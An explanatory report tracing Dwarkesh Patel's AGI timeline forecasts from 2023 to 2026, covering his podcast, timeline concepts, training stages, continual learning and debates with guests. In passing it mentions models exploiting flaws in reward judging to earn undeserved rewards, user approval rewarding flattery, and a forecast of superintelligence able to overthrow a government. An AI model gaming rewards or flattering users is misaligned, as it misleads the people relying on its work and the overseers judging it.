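# Dwarkesh Patel's shift toward longer AGI timelines in 2025, and his return to shorter ones in 2026

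## Who Dwarkesh Patel is and what a timeline forecast says

Dwarkesh Patel is an Indian-born writer and podcaster in the San Francisco Bay Area. He hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history, and since 2023 he has also written essays on how soon AI might do most of the intellectual work that people now do. Researchers call such a forecast a timeline, and Patel has publicly changed his twice. In June 2025 he wrote on his podcast's site (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that trying to use language models in his podcast work had lengthened his timelines. Seventeen months later, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected superintelligence by 2030.

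### The podcast and its listeners

Patel started the show in 2020, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, and first called it The Lunar Society. It stayed small for years. In an August 2024 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he recalled that Anil Varanasi, one of his few hundred listeners at the time, had given him $10,000 to work on it full time for six months after college. For the next two years, he wrote, he was always about two months from quitting. By the time of the update, he had hundreds of thousands of listeners.

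He said he published one interview every other week on average, spent about two weeks preparing for each, and picked guests by how much the preparation would teach him. Friends tutored him in economics, computer hardware and physics. He thought interrupting a conversation to explain things to the audience was annoying, patronising and of little use. He had expected his episode with the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken to be too technical for most people, but it drew more listeners than the previous two, which featured famous chief executives.

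The episodes that the Dwarkesh Podcast site lists among its most popular run from about an hour and a half to four and a half hours. In 2026 Patel also began hosting discussions between researchers. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he brought together John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill because he wanted to hear the details of what was happening at the frontier.

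Many of Patel's listeners build AI systems. *Sponsor the podcast*, the Dwarkesh Podcast's page for prospective advertisers, reports a June 2024 survey of more than 660 listeners and viewers. Of these, 45.1% worked in AI, and about a quarter were researchers, 41% engineers and 15% chief executives, with some overlap. Patel points out that the sample is biased because respondents found the survey through his Twitter account. People who follow a host on social media are probably closer to his subjects than the average listener. Even if the true share working in AI were half as large, it would still be tens of thousands of people.

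In TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, Tharin Pillay called him "vital listening" for people working on the technology. Pillay also reported a complaint that podcasts like his are too friendly to technology leaders and let them meander where a newspaper reporter would press. A similar concern applies to *The Scaling Era* (2025), the book Patel made with Gavin Leech from his interviews. *Between Hype and History*, a review of the book in American Affairs, opens by noting that oral historians have traditionally recorded people outside the halls of power, such as steelworkers and coal miners. Many of Patel's interviewees run or work for the companies whose progress they are forecasting. Patel works for none of those companies, though Google has long sponsored the show.

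### An outsider in a researchers' argument

Patel does not claim technical authority. "I'm not an AI researcher," he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025, just before disagreeing with Douglas and Bricken, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, about how soon there would be reliable computer-use agents, AI systems that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In November 2026, a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that he did use it daily and that the job was "debatable". By then he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had run a study of why the first stage of model training has improved since 2019. Patel had spent tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000, on computing for the study.

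People quote him anyway, more because of his position than his credentials. He hears specialists' arguments at length, often before they appear in print, and then deliberately publishes his own views where those specialists can reply. In the 2024 update, he wrote that his AI interviews had become far better after he published his own essay on the subject. He also considered preparing for interviews in a new way, by writing down his answer to the most interesting question in a guest's field and then asking the guest why it was wrong.

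Other people who write about AI respond to Patel's essays and podcast episodes. The first comment under his June 2025 essay is from an author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and focuses partly on AI risk, reviewed the year's forecasts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* Its sources included Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the forecasting site Metaculus and the *AI 2027* authors' own model. Mowshowitz (2026) went through a November 2026 episode point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, four days after the episode came out.

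Patel is a useful case to study because he has put his reasons in writing at each stage and most of the people who influenced him did so on the record, though this doesn't make his forecasts accurate.

### What a timeline says

A complete timeline forecast gives a milestone, a date and the probability of reaching the milestone by that date. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported a forecast with all three. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, put the chance at 1 in 3 that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, provided nobody slows AI development down in the meantime. Many public statements are less complete. The subtitle of Patel's November 2026 essay, "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030", gives a milestone and a date but no probability, so "expect" could mean 55% or 90%.

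A single forecast date should summarize a spread of probabilities. A forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 30% by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2050. Her median date, by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2034, and that is the date a journalist will print. A government deciding whether to prepare for 2028 needs the 10% figure. Another forecaster could have the same median and think there is almost no chance of the milestone arriving before 2030.

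The milestone causes more confusion than the spread. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, but speakers define it differently. Two people might agree that AI will match good programmers in 2028, be able to do any office job in 2034, and have taken over nearly all work, including physical work, in 2045. If asked when AGI will arrive, the one thinking of programmers would say 2028 and the one thinking of the whole economy would say 2045. An audience would take them for an optimist and a sceptic, even though they expect the same progress.

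Something close to this happened on the podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, whose earlier episode was titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for a different milestone, full automation, was 2040. Asked about the same milestone, an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Kokotajlo's probability was at least two and a half times Erdil's, but both thought the difference modest. Patel had expected a debate and found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

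Patel's own dates need the same care, because they refer to different milestones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?*, from December 2023, considered AI that can automate most cognitive labour and speed up further AI progress. In June 2025 he gave dates for two narrower milestones, handling a small business's taxes from start to finish and learning on the job as well as a human employee. In November 2026 he gave one for superintelligence. The difference between two of these dates therefore reflects the change of milestone as well as the change in his views.

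### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start random. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. At each step, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Researchers call the average error the loss and measure it on text kept out of the training set.

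In *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 Bankless interview, Patel explained why predicting text produces useful skills. The text includes scientific papers and computer code, and a model cannot predict those very well without learning some science and programming. The loss also falls predictably as developers add computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend on it. Patel cited an estimate that the computing power going into the leading models had grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

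The second relevant stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model tries to solve problems whose answers a computer can check, chiefly in mathematics and coding, and each success strengthens the patterns in the weights that produced it. Patel described the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model, in which the model is shown some problems with the reasoning written out and then attempts the rest unaided. The method works only once a model can succeed some of the time, since a model that always fails earns no reward to learn from. It also needs an automatic check, such as running code against its tests, and no comparable check exists for whether an edited interview reads well.

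Both stages take an enormous amount of material. Models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they improve little from each example or attempt. Patel pointed out that by eighteen, a person has taken in less than a tenth of the information that goes into training a language model.

### What happens after release

Once training ends, the developer ordinarily fixes the weights and releases the model. Every customer uses the same weights, and using the model does not change them. A model can still adapt within a session, because the text it predicts from includes everything in the session so far. If a user asks at the start for dates with the day before the month, later answers will use that format. This is called in-context learning, and it ends with the session. A new session the next day starts from the same weights, without the instruction.

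Sessions cannot grow forever either, since a model can take in only so much text at once. One remedy is context compaction, in which the software replaces a long session with a short written summary so that the model can keep working, though without anything the summary leaves out. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, does this.

Continual learning, which Patel also calls continuous or online learning, means lasting improvement from experience on the job, of the kind an employee shows after six months. It could arrive in stages. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, an *AI 2027* author described a halfway stage from that scenario, in which a company retrains its model every week, and later every day, on fresh data that includes records of real work. The model's weights would then change with experience, but in batches and for all users at once.

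Recursive self-improvement is a different loop, and the two are easy to confuse because both produce better AI. In this one, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on what else each round needs. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build its successor, the successor takes six months to build the next, and the time keeps halving. The total never exceeds twenty-four months, however many generations follow. This is called an intelligence explosion. If every round also needs three months of data collection that greater intelligence can't shorten, the rounds take fifteen months, then nine, then six, and eventually level off at a little over three months each. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether data would limit progress in this way.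 It describes a hard search for strong bottlenecks and concludes that they probably wouldn't stop an explosion from accelerating, though they would slow it.

Such an explosion is expected to produce superintelligence, a word that also has more than one sense. In November 2026 Patel used it for AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He distinguished this from matching the best humans at AI research alone, which he expects AI to do first. In the Bankless interview he had emphasized what a population of AIs could do together, because developers can copy a skilled model without limit, run it faster than a person thinks, and merge what the copies have learned. Christiano's version, in the forecast above, is about power over a government. An AI might meet one of these definitions years before another.

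### Four dated statements

Patel has talked about timelines in dozens of interviews, often in passing. Four essays set out his position at length, and this report uses them to trace how it changed. The dates given are for first publication; a recorded version of the third essay followed on 23 December 2025.

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | *Will scaling work?* |
| 2 June 2025 | *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* |
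| 2 December 2025 | *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* |
| 13 November 2026 | *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* |

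## What Patel said about AGI from 2023 to May 2025

Patel wrote in June 2025 that his timelines had lengthened, but his earlier writing doesn't show that they had been short. He took fast scenarios seriously and often defended them against skeptical guests, but the AGI forecast he had put in writing, with a date and a probability, was 70% by 2040. His essays of January and April 2025 give no date.

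### The debate he wrote with himself

In December 2023, Patel published *Will scaling work?* on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. It is a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic, about whether developers could reach AGI by training ever larger language models on more data.

The sceptic first argues that there is too little text to train on. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of data, and it is most efficient to increase both together. By a rough extrapolation, training an AI to write a scientific paper as well as a person would take about 10³⁵ arithmetic operations, a billion times more than the biggest models of 2023. If weights and data grow equally, each must increase by the square root of a billion, or about 32,000 times. Patel himself estimated that the data needed was 100,000 times the text that seemed to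 exist. He worried that people who heard "five orders of magnitude" would picture a fivefold gap, which a few clever tricks might close.

Developers might escape the shortage of training data by having models produce their own, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The sceptic doubts this because there is no test for new reasoning like the win or loss that ends a game of Go, and because searching through possible thoughts would take far more computing power than searching through moves. The believer replies that reinforcement learning can start with a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and train it to succeed ninety times, after which developers can set harder problems. The believer also argues that a model can be an imperfect judge of reasoning, as long as it is better at judging reasoning than at producing it.

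At the time, the evidence for this was mostly the confidence of insiders. Researchers told Patel that they expected the method to work but couldn't say why. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed on the podcast that data would not stop progress, but declined to give details. The sceptic answers that the word of people with money at stake can't replace a published result. Patel, speaking for himself at the end, agreed that language models were in deep trouble if the method failed. By May 2025, the believer's view had held up well on this point, which had worried Patel most in 2023. When Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken came on the show that month for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), they could discuss the success of reinforcement learning on language models as a fact.

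The characters also disagree about whether models generalize to things unlike their training examples. The sceptic complains that popular tests reward memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which tested whether models could complete changes to real software unaided, GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Models that could name Tom Cruise's mother could not say who her son was when given her name. None of the common tests measured whether a model could do a job for a month.

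The believer sees these as the failings of an immature system, and points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and that companies could scale up another 10,000-fold before spending 1% of world output. The believer also argues that good prediction takes real understanding. The sceptic replies that the training process did the working out and the model is only its product.

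An appendix contains an early version of a concern Patel would have in 2025. The sceptic argues that a child who is told the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently at once, while a model has to encounter the idea many times, in many contexts, before it can use it.

### What 70% by 2040 meant

Patel thought the believers in scaling had a better record of prediction than the sceptics. Several believers had described the course of AI progress years in advance, while no sceptic had predicted a model that would do as well as GPT-4 without really generalizing. But he also noted that fusion power and flying cars had looked possible in theory and proved very hard. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right and language models were a dead end.

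These two probabilities add up to 100%, which excludes the possibility that language models produce AGI in, say, 2045. They are better read as odds on which side of the argument is right than as a full probability distribution over dates. Patel gave no median date. Spreading the 70% evenly from the start of 2024 to the start of 2040 puts the median in 2035, and giving more weight to the early years makes it earlier. He added that AI companies were publishing little of their research and that he expected whatever he didn't know to shorten his timelines.

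Patel's timeline in late 2023 was short by the standards of most professions but moderate among the people he interviewed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that Metaculus forecasts for AGI had moved from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 "two or three years ago" and then to 2030 by April 2025. A median around 2035 would have been somewhat earlier than the Metaculus forecast in late 2023, though Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI. It was much later than the estimate from Amodei, who, as Patel remembered it, had told him in 2023 that AGI was about two years away.

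### Writing about AGI without dating it

Patel's next long essay on AI, *What fully automated firms will look like*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025, assumes AGI and imagines a company in which AIs do every job. He described how copying and merging models could change management. Copies of the chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every product, while a central AI absorbed what the copies learned from customers and colleagues.

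The essay describes what would follow AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so someone who expected AGI in 2045 could agree with all of it. Patel wrote that he was "25% sure" that it roughly described how firms of AGIs would work, and he said he was not predicting what GPT-5 would do. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argued on his show three months later that full automation of remote work was about twenty years away. The essay does assume AIs that learn from their work and share what they learn, which the models of 2025 could not do.

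His book, *The Scaling Era*, is no better as evidence of when he expected AGI, because it presents his guests' opinions side by side. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AMA* with Douglas and Bricken at the book's launch, Patel described a page where one guest cites primate brains as evidence for scaling and a later page where the economist Tyler Cowen explains why he doesn't expect explosive growth.

Patel also talked about timelines informally in the same conversation. Asked about long-term goals, he said that AGI made the long term harder to talk about. Asked how he was preparing for fast timelines, he said that if they happened, there would be a six-month period of historic decisions, and it might be useful to have an AI podcast then. Bricken had stopped paying into his retirement account, and Patel joked that he had never looked into opening one. When they discussed careers, Patel said that models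 lacked the long-term coherence needed to build a successful company, or even to find an office. He clearly took the possibility of early AGI seriously, but he didn't predict it in any of these remarks.

### Why had the models discovered nothing?

Patel repeatedly asked why language models, which had memorized far more than any person, had not made a single new discovery by connecting two things they knew. He first put the question to Amodei in 2023. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would be finding connections all the time.

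Patel gave examples of people doing so. Don Swanson noticed that the effects of magnesium deficiency on the brain resemble those of a migraine, and magnesium supplements turned out to help. David Anthony saw that languages across Europe and India share words for things like wheels and carts, which have existed for only about 6,000 years. He inferred that the languages came from one ancient people, about a decade before genetic evidence pointed to the same group.

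Alexander answered that people miss obvious connections too. English speakers use "happen", "perhaps" and "hapless" for years without noticing that they share a root, because nobody notices a link until they are thinking of both words at once. He said that finding a connection takes good instincts about where to look, and that nobody had tried very hard to give a model those instincts. Patel objected that Alexander's own blog was full of such connections.

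Another reader had suggested that clever people had already found the easy connections. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, a list of open problems from April 2025, Patel replied that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of facts. A thousand facts make about half a million pairs, and two thousand make about two million, so people could hardly have found them all. But this also supports Alexander's argument, because a model couldn't check that many pairs either without knowing which ones were promising.

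Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander's co-author on *AI 2027*, blamed training, because predicting the next word of an existing text gives a model little reason to look for connections that nobody has written down. When he added that it would be very hard to build a training environment for scientific discovery, Patel said perhaps this was a reason for longer timelines. Kokotajlo disagreed, because in his scenario AIs first master coding and then help researchers solve the harder problems. Douglas gave much the same explanation as Kokotajlo in the AMA, saying that models would need reinforcement learning on something like the work of a research student, which the field hadn't seriously tried.

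Patel himself suspected that creativity and learning efficiency were "basically the same thing", and that Einstein's gift was to generalize from very little. If so, the models' failure to make discoveries and their need for enormous amounts of data had the same cause. He offered no test of this idea.

Patel recognized that the question could support either longer or shorter timelines. Language models might lack general intelligence, but once they had it, their knowledge would make them formidable immediately. The question also rested on a premise that could become outdated. Patel knew that Google DeepMind had claimed a discovery made with a language model, though he hadn't looked into it, and by November 2026 he was writing about an avalanche of AI results in mathematics.

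### April 2025: two years or twenty

Alexander and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 and explained it to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same day. In their scenario, coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026, and by 2027 they can do the programming in AI research better than people can. Kokotajlo's team guessed that algorithms would then improve about five times as fast. Overall progress would be only about 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of computing power would grow at its usual pace. AIs that could do all of the research would improve algorithms 25 times as fast, and superintelligent ones hundreds of times as fast or more.

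Patel found this hard to believe from the start. He asked why he shouldn't begin with a 0.01% chance of something so wild and demand overwhelming evidence before making it the central forecast. Alexander replied that there was no neutral starting point, because AI had been improving steadily and anyone who expected it to stop also had to explain why.

Patel then asked why more researchers would matter so much. His friends at AI companies told him that only 20 or 30 people worked on the core of pretraining, and if the number of researchers were the constraint, Google would have moved all its best engineers there. Kokotajlo largely agreed. His model assumed that extra researchers quickly stopped helping, and the acceleration came from AIs that think faster than people and choose better experiments.

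Kokotajlo also pointed to speed when Patel doubted that a million AIs could quickly learn to work as an organization. Patel suggested that it might take them five years. Kokotajlo replied that at fifty times human speed, five years would give them 250 years of experience. That reply applies to any delay that consists of thinking and talking, but not to delays in the physical world, where Patel's objections were stronger. He said that AIs might need to be at work in the economy to get the data for learning as people do, and that they could not speed this up. Kokotajlo thought that AIs learning to do AI research would find most of what they needed inside the data centre, because the research took place there.

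In this interview, Kokotajlo asked Patel to suppose that superintelligence existed in early 2028, and to say when robots and factories could then keep going without people. Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but "maybe 2040". His 2023 essay gave the same year for a much earlier milestone. His answer to Kokotajlo shows that he expected the physical economy to change more slowly than his guests did, but it was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive, since the question assumed superintelligence already existed.

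The disagreement was narrower than the format made it look. Alexander saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they did in the scenario he was defending. Patel wrote that he had come in sceptical, and said he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing.

Later that month, Patel argued the other side on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu, who had worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI. They had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel had invested. Erdil said he expected AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it perhaps five years sooner.

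Besiroglu based his argument on how often major new abilities appear. Over the previous ten years or so, the computing power used in training had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. A major ability, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, had arrived with about every three factors of ten. He thought developers could afford three or four more factors of ten before AI took a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would bring one more major ability, but he could think of several that remote work might need, including staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. The rest would take longer because spending could no longer grow as fast.

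Patel said of the models, "They're almost there." Turning a pretrained model into a good chatbot had taken only about 1% more computing power, and teaching it to reason had also taken little, so he asked why teaching it to act independently should be different. Besiroglu replied that these steps seemed small only because of everything developers had already built, and that a reasoning model would have seemed impossible in 2015.

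Patel also cited measurements by the evaluation group METR, which showed the length of tasks that AI could complete doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month in seven or eight doublings, or a little over four years. Erdil objected that METR had to choose compact tasks with clear scores, while real research is vague and sprawling. He also said that people underestimate how much jobs involve. For example, booking flights is only a small part of a travel agent's day.

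In the previous episode, Patel had pressed his guests on the lack of discoveries by AI. This time Erdil brought it up, asking whether a reasoning model had ever produced a mathematical idea that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, and Patel protested that such models had existed for only six months. Patel often raised whatever point a guest most needed to answer, so he sounded like a doubter in one episode and an enthusiast in the next.

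His remark in the AMA is better evidence because he was describing himself. He said that talking to the Epoch researchers over the past week had changed his mind about "some pretty fundamental things" concerning an intelligence explosion and transformative AI. He didn't say in which direction, but given what Erdil and Besiroglu believed, he probably came to expect slower progress. He changed his mind because of arguments, at least two months before he published an essay that gave his own experience as the reason.

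### Doubts before the June essay

In the April 2025 essay, Patel asked how much the AI of the day would change the world if progress stopped, and wrote that he had become "more bearish" about its economic value after using it to build small apps for his podcast. He couldn't give the models feedback that made them better over time, and they handled messy, unforeseen details badly. The passage refers to the AIs of March 2025, so he may have written it before either of the April interviews came out.

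He had also begun to ask what AI models were missing. He wondered whether developers would find a way of learning between pretraining, which he compared to skimming every textbook ever written, and in-context learning. Perhaps a model could update its weights after reflecting on feedback or setting itself practice problems. But he was not yet sure that weak economic results meant weak AI. He pointed out that a steam engine would have been useless in a village in 1500 because nothing around it was built to use one. Near the end he asked how far people should shift their views toward the latest compelling story, when a clever person could always raise a new consideration that reversed the conclusion.

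On 22 May 2025, Anthropic researchers Douglas and Bricken appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The episode discussed continual learning as a possible bottleneck early on and the automation of white-collar work near the end. Douglas and Bricken argued that companies could automate that work with data they could already obtain, even without a new breakthrough in general intelligence. If they were right, the flaws Patel had found in his apps could be fixed by collecting the right examples for each job. Patel published his disagreement eleven days later.

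## His attempts to automate podcast work, and the missing ability to learn

Patel tried out the argument of his June 2025 essay during his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Douglas and Bricken. Douglas told him that models would start learning on the job over the next year or two, and that the difficulty was more social than technical. Patel wasn't sure. He said that nobody had vetoed AI at his own company, but that when he tried to get models to do his work, they lacked a couple of abilities that people have. He made the full case on the podcast's site on 2 June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*.

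### A hundred hours of building tools

Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for podcast post-production. He asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts to read as if a person had edited them, and to find passages worth posting on Twitter. He also tried writing essays with a model, passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks and called that impressive.

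He also thought the tasks should have suited language models unusually well, because each was short and self-contained and began and ended with text. In April he had been unsure whether AI's economic effect was small because the models were weak or because businesses hadn't reorganized around them. Now he wrote that large companies had changed so little because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of language models, not because their managers were stodgy.

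He wrote that the experience had extended his timelines, without saying from what date or by how much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced Patel's Twitter summary of the essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). In the summary, Patel described his timelines as "slightly longer" than those of many of his guests. Some of those guests expected AGI within two years, so he could still have expected it soon.

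### From a middling score to a missing ability

A new employee might also start at 5, so that score alone wouldn't lengthen anyone's timeline. Patel was bothered that the model would still be at 5 six months later, because his feedback didn't change its weights. His editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what excited him and what the audience liked. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

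He had also seen models improve, but only within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, he gave it an outline and asked for one passage at a time. Its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs were bad. He would replace a bad paragraph with his own and show it to the model, which could then suggest a good next one. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style.

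This is the most informative of his trials because the model, the essay and the writer stayed the same, and the suggestions improved once the session contained an example of what he wanted. So the model could already write to his taste but couldn't retain what it had learned about it. He described nothing similar for transcripts or clips. A model might choose dull clips because it can't tell which moments are interesting, even if it remembers his corrections. In that case he would need a model that is better at judging interviews, with or without continual learning.

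Patel explained the problem with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for a third. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Each student represents a new session with a model, and the instructions represent the prompt.

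The comparison works best for skills that people can't easily put into words. An editor's sense of which moment in a three-hour interview will hold an audience is probably one, unlike a rule about where to put commas. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because a language model has already trained on more prose than anyone could read, while a beginner who reads about breath control has never played a note. The model is more like an accomplished musician, who can make much better use of written instructions.

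### Why the existing remedies didn't satisfy him

The simplest remedy is to write the lessons into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of every session. Patel found that adjusting this prompt did not make a model improve in anything close to the way an employee does.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its gains last. But someone has to build an environment for each skill, with practice tasks and a way of scoring them. Patel's editors had learned without anyone doing that for every part of their job. In May, he had asked Douglas and Bricken whether the need for such environments meant a decade of laborious work on sub-skills. Douglas answered that developers could trade off spending on people to design lessons against spending on computing power to let the model make more attempts.

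Scoring would still be a problem in Patel's work, where no automatic check exists. Douglas warned that even a user's thumbs-up can be a terrible reward signal, because people approve of flattery. When Claude gave Douglas code that was 90% right, he sometimes closed the suggestion and copied out the part he wanted. A training system that counted this as a rejection would teach the model to avoid nearly perfect work.

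Patel considered a more flexible version, in which a smarter model takes general feedback, invents its own practice problems and trains on them. He thought this sounded really hard, and he didn't know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to the models of the time.

The remaining option was context compaction, but he expected summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, because much of what matters in software is already text. He had seen them fail even there. He and Claude Code would work out an optimization together, he would run the command that compacts the session, and Claude Code would often undo the optimization afterwards because the summary had left out the reason for it.

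This happens because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, the software must choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. A summary of a session leaves things out, so two different histories can have the same summary, and a model that sees only the summary can't tell which history it had. For example, a programmer might choose an odd file format in one session because the usual one made the program very slow, while in another session the odd format is left over from an early draft. If both summaries record only the format, changing it looks equally sensible in both cases. A longer summary reduces the risk but takes up room that the model needs for its work.

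Claude Code and similar tools build each summary on the previous one, so each round can only discard more of the original history, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). An Anthropic summarizing prompt in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) instructs the model to record anything helpful, including the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned. The summary keeps the reason for an old decision only if the model identifies it as helpful.

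### How many jobs would go if progress stopped

Patel used the argument to dispute Douglas and Bricken's claim that companies could automate white-collar work just by collecting enough data. Bricken had predicted this would happen within five years, even if AI progress stalled completely. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he added that it would happen even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed and said the data would be cheap compared with white-collar salaries.

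When Patel quoted Bricken in the essay, he left out the remark about spoon-feeding. The omission matters because Bricken was assuming that developers would stop inventing better methods but would still make a huge training effort, collecting examples of one job after another.

Patel thought that if all AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected much the same result if developers gathered more data but made no progress on continual learning. He gave the example of his own transcripts, which Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite. He still hired a person to do it, because the person would learn his preferences and improve.

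He didn't show how he arrived at 25%, and the figure doesn't follow from his argument, which explains why a model might do many of an employee's tasks without being able to take over the job. But employment can fall even if no model takes over a job. Imagine a company with ten editors who each spend 40% of their time on tasks that a model does well enough. With the model, six editors could do the same amount of work. The company might cut four jobs or publish more, depending on how much more its customers want to read.

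In a related objection, Mowshowitz argued that businesses would gradually rebuild their work around what models could do, rather than give up when a model couldn't directly take over a person's role. On this view, models stuck at the level of 2025 could still transform the economy. Neither he nor Patel had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

### Why the same argument made him optimistic about later decades

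Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning made him bearish about the next few years but especially bullish about the decades after. His long-term optimism came from the idea that once models could learn on the job, their copies could pool their experience, as he had imagined in his January essay on automated firms.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 copies of a model working in different jobs for a year and can merge what they learn. Each copy would end the year with 10,000 years of experience, while a person in one of those jobs would gain one. When Patel described the idea in May, Douglas pointed out that it would work even if the models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people. In this example, each copy would still gain ten years of experience in one year.

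Patel called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It differs from recursive self-improvement because the model gets better by doing ordinary jobs, and no AI has to do AI research. Patel thought the model might quickly become, in effect, a superintelligence without further improvement in algorithms. He therefore expected a large jump once models gained the ability, though he thought the lack of it would hold AI back for years. He gave even odds that models would learn as well as human employees by 2032. He also expected plenty of warning, since companies have reason to release new methods early and the first versions would be visibly broken.

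The merging may be harder than one would expect from the arithmetic. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that attempts to update a model's weights while it is in use typically end in catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages skills the model already had. Otherwise, developers have to keep the updates very small, because a day's work contains so little useful data. Many employers would also object to a developer pooling what a model learned from their private business with what it learned from a competitor's.

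### Greenblatt: a difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed with much of the essay and shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought Patel was wrong to treat reinforcement learning as different in kind from human learning. He argued that people at work can tell from a colleague's reaction or from the result whether something went well, and adjust. A model could get feedback the same way, without anyone having to build a special environment for each skill.

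He argued that models do this badly because they have poor sample efficiency and are poor at self-verification, which means correctly judging whether their own work is good. Self-verification has to be robust, since a model in training will exploit any mistake in the judging to earn rewards it doesn't deserve. Greenblatt considered both weaknesses matters of degree and said that AI was improving at both.

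Whether he is right matters a lot for forecasting. If models lack some kind of learning altogether, someone has to invent it, and no trend shows when that will happen, whereas ordinary progress might be enough if they already have a weak form of it. But Greenblatt had little public evidence of how fast the weak form was improving. When another reader asked for some, he acknowledged that there wasn't great evidence of recent gains in reinforcement learning algorithms, and inferred progress mainly from how much AI companies stood to gain from it.

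*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap that remained more than a year later. More than fifty specialists wrote 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an AI agent must pass each level to reach the next, which requires what it learned earlier. Across 17 combinations of model and supporting software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks.

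The rule about unlocking levels somewhat understates the agents' ability, because an agent that fails level two never gets to try the three levels after it. The effect of feedback is better evidence about learning. Feedback improved the agents' work by about five points, which fits Greenblatt's view that the difference is one of degree. But a manager whose corrections helped an employee that little would probably share Patel's frustration.

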